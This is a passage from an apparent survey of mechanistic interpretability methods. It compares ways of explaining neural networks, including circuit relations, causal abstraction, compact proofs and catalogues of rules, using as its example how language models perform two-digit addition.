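Researchers can also use redundancy to explain away a failed prediction. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looked for heads that make a chest X-ray model depend on irrelevant annotations in the images. Removing the main candidate changed 5 per cent of predictions, with no significant difference between annotated and normal images. Removing three candidates changed 10 per cent, and affected normal images at least as much as annotated ones. The paper concludes that many heads must carry the annotation signal redundantly. But the result would look the same if the three heads had nothing to do with annotations. Finding a larger group of heads whose removal mainly affects annotated images would be evidence for redundancy.

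Mueller proposes measuring effects on intermediate features as well as on the output. A circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but nothing that fed into it. When he measured effects on that feature's activation instead, he found features for single numbers. These feed into features for lists of numbers, which then feed into features for increasing sequences. This method makes the explanation longer, since the new circuit also included less useful features, such as one for numbers inside citations. It would suit the indirect heuristics in arithmetic, which act through later neurons and may have little visible effect on the answer.

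### Searching for "or" relations

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for redundancy directly by sorting the connections in a circuit into three kinds. A component may need all its inputs (AND), need only one of them (OR), or add them up (ADDER). They tell these apart by damaging a single input in a working run and, separately, restoring a single input in a damaged run.

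| Relation | Damage one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | large effect | almost none |
| OR | almost none | large effect |
| ADDER | partial effect | partial effect |

Most methods for finding circuits only damage the network, so they miss some or all of the inputs to an OR. Chen and colleagues run both damage and restoration experiments and compare the connections each finds. They classify connections found only by damage as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

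In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, researchers checked the AND, OR and ADDER labels by cutting one or two inputs to the same component. For AND relations, cutting two did about as much harm as cutting one. For OR relations, cutting one did almost nothing, and for ADDER relations, cutting two did much more harm than cutting one. The OR relations almost always joined heads with the same role. The combined method also produced more consistent circuits across searches with 30 different random seeds.

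The method requires both kinds of run, and the two lists must be about equally long, or it will mislabel some ADDER connections as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues also concede that their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones, so the benefit is mainly a better account of how the parts relate.

If one recorded only whether the answer was right, neither experiment would detect the three rules. Damaging one rule leaves 2 points against 1.5, and restoring one to a network that has lost all three gives 1 against 1.5, so neither changes the answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far the model's whole distribution of output probabilities shifts, which would correctly identify the rules as an ADDER. In their circuits, ADDER relations contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds, as one would expect when many components each contribute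 to the answer. They tested the method on names, years and grammatical agreement, but not on addition.

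## What form should the explanation of such a network take?

Sorting a circuit's connections into AND, OR and ADDER relations shows how its parts combine, but it doesn't explain how a model gets from 48 + 27 to 75. Researchers have offered explanations in the form of a program, a set of programs, a catalogue of rules, a formula for many neurons at once, a description of shapes, and an account of training. We can compare them by how much of the network's behaviour each one covers, how long it is, whether interventions on the network confirm it, and whether it shows where the network makes mistakes.

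### One program for the whole network

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to run a program. An early answer required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's states, and critics objected that one is too easy to find. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a stricter standard called causal abstraction, which requires the network to match the program both when the network runs normally and when we interfere with it.

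They describe both the network and the program as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others, and an intervention overrides one of these rules, for instance by fixing a variable at 1. Matching the two models requires a translation, τ, from states of the network to states of the program, and another, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the program. The program is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

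τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the program under ω(i)

We then get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the program.

Their worked example is a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The matching program checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, and answers yes if the two checks agree. In the network, two neurons handle the first check by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so their activations are the same exactly when x₁ equals x₂. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the checks disagree and the answer is no. If we copy in the activations of these two neurons from a run on 1, 0, 0, 1, the first check fails too, the checks agree, and both the program and the network answer yes.

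An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the proposed program predicts the network's answer after each swap. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer. A variable in the program may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers usually train a rotation of the residual stream that gathers it into a few directions. Feucht and colleagues used a search of this kind to locate the sum inside Llama-3.1-8B.

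We can distinguish two possible programs for two-digit addition with a single swap. While the network computes 48 + 27, we replace what it has computed from the units digits with what it computes from them in 41 + 22. If the network uses column addition, the units total changes from 15 to 3, the carry disappears, and the answer becomes 63. If it instead combines a rough size with a last digit, as the attribution graphs suggest Claude 3.5 Haiku does, the size stays near 75 and the answer becomes 73.

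A program is a short explanation that interventions can test directly, but it explains mistakes less well. To match a network exactly, a program must give the network's answer on every input. GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so no correct addition program can match it exactly, and an approximate match leaves those errors unexplained. A program can still sometimes show which step failed. For example, Feucht and colleagues traced many of Llama's errors on months to the step that converts a correct total into a month.

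### When the translation does the work

The definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on how complicated the translation may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, almost any program matches almost any network. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
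- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output
- the program's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers
- the network solves the task

If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input, look up the value that the program's variable should have, and, after a swap, set new activations that produce whatever answer the program requires. The map then does the calculation, so in the swap from 41 + 22, one such map would make the network output 63 and another would make it output 73.

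Sutter and colleagues show that such maps are also easy to train. They used the unfinished sentences about two people and a gift on which Wang and colleagues had tested GPT-2 small. The program they used identifies which of two word orders a sentence follows, then names the recipient. A flexible non-linear map aligned this program perfectly with untrained language models from the Pythia family. It could also align the program with trained Pythia models that were too small to solve the task. In a separate experiment with a small network that compares pairs of vectors, non-linear maps scored over 80 per cent when the weights were random.

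One reply is to allow only rotations, as most researchers do. Sutter and colleagues found that the score with rotations followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model's own performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end, whereas their most flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. The restriction matters little for numbers represented on circles, because each circle lies in a plane, and swapping the network's activity in that plane swaps the number's position on the circle. But it assumes that networks store information in straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues concede that they cannot formally justify this assumption. Their rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

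*Parasite Features* (2026) extends this doubt to linear maps. It describes conditions under which a linear map finds a feature that imitates the program's variable through an unrelated pathway. In one test on grammatical agreement, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed on some of the harder tasks, and combining them with a more general linear map made such spurious pathways more likely.

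A better safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names did not work on sentences with other names. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar check on the helix. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for judging whether a system runs a program.

### Different programs for different inputs

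In practice, a program often matches a network only part of the time. If 70 per cent of the swaps succeed, the program could be mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) raises this problem and proposes dividing the inputs into groups and matching each group with its own program.

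They trained GPT-2 small further until it could perfectly add any three numbers from 1 to 10, X + Y + Z, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They then wrote seven programs. Three keep one number separate, three add two numbers before the third, and one holds only the finished total. Through layer 4, each number could be swapped on its own, so the model had not started adding. By layer 11, only the total could be swapped. In between, the best partial sum was X + Y, probably because the model reads from left to right and can see X when it processes Y, but not Z. Even that program matched only some of the swaps.

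The program that holds only the total matched the network perfectly at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this program trivial because it doesn't explain how the network computes the total. They define an explanation's strength as the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial program, and its faithfulness as the interchange intervention accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial program therefore gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength.

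To build the groups, they record for each program and each pair of inputs whether the swap works in both directions, in one or in neither. For each program, they collect the inputs whose swaps succeed most often, stopping before the average success rate falls below a chosen threshold. The program with the largest group keeps it. They repeat this with the remaining inputs, and assign any that no program can handle to the trivial program.

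At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single programs when the threshold was 0.9 or higher, but not at 0.8, where there was no difference. A second task, evaluating short logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", had only 64 inputs. With perfect faithfulness, single programs covered at most half of them, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent.

These results are less impressive than they look. The procedure chooses each group by which swaps succeed, so high faithfulness within a group is partly guaranteed, and the score counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. A group also doesn't have to follow any rule a person could state, and if it can only be described by listing its members, the explanation starts to resemble a lookup table.

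For two-digit addition, one could assign 41 + 22 to one program and 48 + 27, which needs a carry, to another. This would suit a network that switches between methods better than a bag of heuristics, where several rules act on the same sum at once. A single program with parallel variables, such as the sum's approximate size and last digit, fits a bag of heuristics better. Grouping inputs this way also doesn't show where the network errs, because the trivial group contains the inputs that the explanation fails on, and the network may get those right.

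### Rules, formulas and shapes

The explanation could be a catalogue of rules instead of a program. For 48 + 27, it would list that the result is odd, ends in 5 and lies between 70 and 80, along with how much each neuron raises the scores of 75, 65 and other candidate answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one such rule, and their knockout experiments confirmed that the rules matter. The catalogue is long, with 3,200 neurons per operator. For addition, that is about one neuron for every 28 of the 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300.

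A complete catalogue should predict mistakes, since we could add up the weights for 75 and for 65 and see which total is larger. The existing catalogue can't do this yet, because Nikankin and colleagues did not measure how much the rules support the wrong answers.

One formula can sometimes replace many rules, as Yip and colleagues' integral and He and colleagues' majority vote do for small networks trained on modular addition. For two-digit addition, a single wave of period 10 can replace ten evenly spaced last-digit neurons, and it also gives the scores of the wrong answers. But if the neurons' peaks bunch together or some neurons are stronger than others, we have to describe them one by one.

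A geometric description specifies where the network represents the numbers and how it moves them. For 48 + 27, the angles for 48 and 27 on the helix's circle of period 100 add up to the angle for 75. Patching confirmed that GPT-J uses the helix for its inputs, and the description also predicts the model's typical mistakes, which for this sum are 65 and 85. The description is weakest on the operation itself, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish how the MLPs combine the two numbers.

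An account of training can explain why so many networks end up with the same structure. Fu and colleagues, for example, trace the waves of period 2, 5 and 10 partly to how often round numbers occur in text. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the training and checking whether the structure changes, as Fu and colleagues did when they moved numbers between passages. Such an account covers many models in a few sentences, but it can't explain why a particular model answers 65 to 48 + 27.

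| Form | Behaviour covered | Length | Confirmed by | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | all inputs, if the match is exact | a few lines and a translation | swapping variables | can locate the failing step |
| Several programs | more inputs as the threshold falls | a few lines each and a list of inputs | swaps within each group | none |
| Catalogue of rules | 91% of important neurons match a rule | 3,200 neurons per operator | knocking out matching neurons | possible in principle |
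| Population formula | regular groups of neurons | one line per group | comparing the formula with the neurons' total | predicts weak inputs, such as the Pizza's opposite pairs |
| Geometric description | most of GPT-J's two-digit addition, except how it adds | nine entries and a matrix per layer | patching in the fitted shape | predicts errors of ten |
| Account of training | many networks at once | a few sentences or a proof | retraining on changed data | none for a particular sum |

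### How short a proof the explanation allows

We can measure coverage and length together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it allows. We can always prove accuracy by running the network on every input, which requires no understanding but takes a long time. A correct explanation should let us skip some of those runs and still guarantee high accuracy.

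"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences on average. The paper's explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so for the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25 nearly all the attention goes to 40.

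There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues prove that in a network of this type, many sequences can be checked through simpler ones. To show that the network handles 12, 40, 7, 25, it is enough to check the sequences that end in 25 and contain only 40, 25 and 12, or only 40, 25 and 7. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, some replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one that depends only on the size of the number being attended to.

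The proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues therefore set the unexplained parts to the values that would do the most harm, rather than to zero or their average, and call this pessimal ablation. The table shows four of their 102 proof strategies, with guaranteed accuracy averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained |
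|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic in the attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The last column counts the numbers we would still have to look up in the network after accepting the explanation. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 points. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by only a further factor of 16, but the guarantee drops by 25 points, even though the networks are as accurate as before. Most of the missing accuracy therefore reflects gaps in the explanation, not mistakes by the networks, so a bound of this kind is a poor guide to where a network errs.

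The main obstacle is small errors that have no pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each close to a simple one. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about every remainder, the possible error in the product became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A guarantee can be improved when two quantities depend on the same number. A crude proof takes the worst case of each quantity separately, although no single value of that number may be the worst for both. Moving the shared part from one quantity to the other before taking the worst cases raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

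The measure does depend on how well an explanation fits. Among proofs that simplified the attention scores in the same way, the guarantee was generally tighter for networks whose actual scores were closer to the simplified ones.

Yip and colleagues applied the idea to an MLP, which the networks above don't have. Zhong and colleagues had listed the output of the Pizza's MLP for every pair of inputs to check that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues object that this list compresses nothing, because it is as long as the behaviour it describes. With a modulus of 59, it requires computing 512 neurons for each of 3,481 pairs, or about 1.8 million activations. Their integral allows a shortcut, because the neurons form rectangles under a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2. Each rectangle's error can therefore be bounded using only its width and its distance from its neuron's phase, and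 one pass through the 512 neurons bounds the total error for all pairs at once.

The guarantee is loose. For the networks that fitted the integral, the median bound was 0.40 of the integral's size, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound. Yip and colleagues attribute the looseness to errors partly cancelling between neighbouring rectangles, which they don't know how to calculate efficiently. However, the computation needed for the bound no longer grows with the number of input pairs.

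Proofs of this kind are of little use for two-digit addition, because Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums through Haiku, which already proves that it gets every one right with that prompt. With numbers up to 999,999 there are a trillion sums, so an explanation that allowed a shorter proof would be valuable. Extending the method to a language model would mean handling many layers, attention and normalisation together, and errors without a pattern could accumulate in more places.

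### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by computing "at least one" and "not both" and checking that both are true, or by computing "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and checking that either is true.

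They searched in both of the usual directions. Starting from the network, they found 85 different circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own, and on average each circuit allowed 535.8 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates. Starting from two candidate programs, they found 159 ways of mapping the programs onto the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each program. That makes about 45,700 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

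The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

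One pragmatic view is that an explanation only has to predict the network's behavior and help us control it, so having several good explanations is not a problem. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They are less convinced by preferring the simplest explanation, because one with an extra neuron may still be right. They also suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for every component it leaves out. In practice, we need to predict AI systems under new conditions, where two explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree.

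Having several explanations is sometimes harmless. Geiger and colleagues show that one can describe the same system with different variables without changing any prediction about interventions. For example, a network adding 48 and 27 that stores 48 and 75 has also stored 27, since 75 − 48 = 27, so "it stores both numbers" and "it stores one number and the sum" may be two descriptions of the same state. The last-digit rules and the wave of period 10 are related in the same way. Column addition and the combination of a rough size with a last digit are not equivalent, because they give 63 and 73 respectively in the swap described above.

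XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added. Two-digit addition has 10,000 inputs and 199 possible answers, which rule out many more candidate explanations, though probably not all but one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a fixed program can align with a fixed network in more than one way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that an exact match under interventions does not by itself determine where in the network each variable is. Claims about what a network computes are therefore safer than claims about which neurons compute it.

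### Long lists and short stories

A list of 3,200 neurons may describe a network without explaining it. Someone who had read the whole list for addition would still have to add up the entries to say why the network produces 75 for 48 + 27. The best answer is to find descriptions that generate the entries. One description generates all the legal-move patterns in Othello, and "one feature for each pair of last digits" would generate a hundred lookup features. The entries that no such description covers are then the part of the network that we don't understand, and we can count them.

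A short explanation, by contrast, can be incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark's four-step account of GPT-J, for example, leaves out part of what the neurons do. The missing part may matter most on particular inputs, as the Pizza algorithm's doubled frequencies do, so an explanation that covers 95 per cent of the variance can still omit what determines the output in hard cases.

Whether an explanation is short also depends on what we compare it with. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has 27 constants for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 numbers. That is far more than the 10,000 answers to two-digit sums, but about 370 times fewer than the neurons' 46 million input values on those sums. The formula is an attempt to capture what would happen if we damaged the network or changed a neuron, which we can't learn from the answers alone.

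For two-digit addition, the most useful explanation would combine a geometric description of the numbers and the sum, a formula for each regular group of neurons, and a list of the neurons that fit neither. A demanding test would be to use it to predict, from the two numbers alone, which of the 10,000 sums the model will get wrong and what it will answer. Sun and colleagues' probes can already predict in most cases whether a model's answer will be right, but they use the model's activations and don't explain the errors. An explanation would both predict and account for errors if it predicted that the model would answer 65 to particular sums that equal 75, and identified the neurons to change so that it answered 75.
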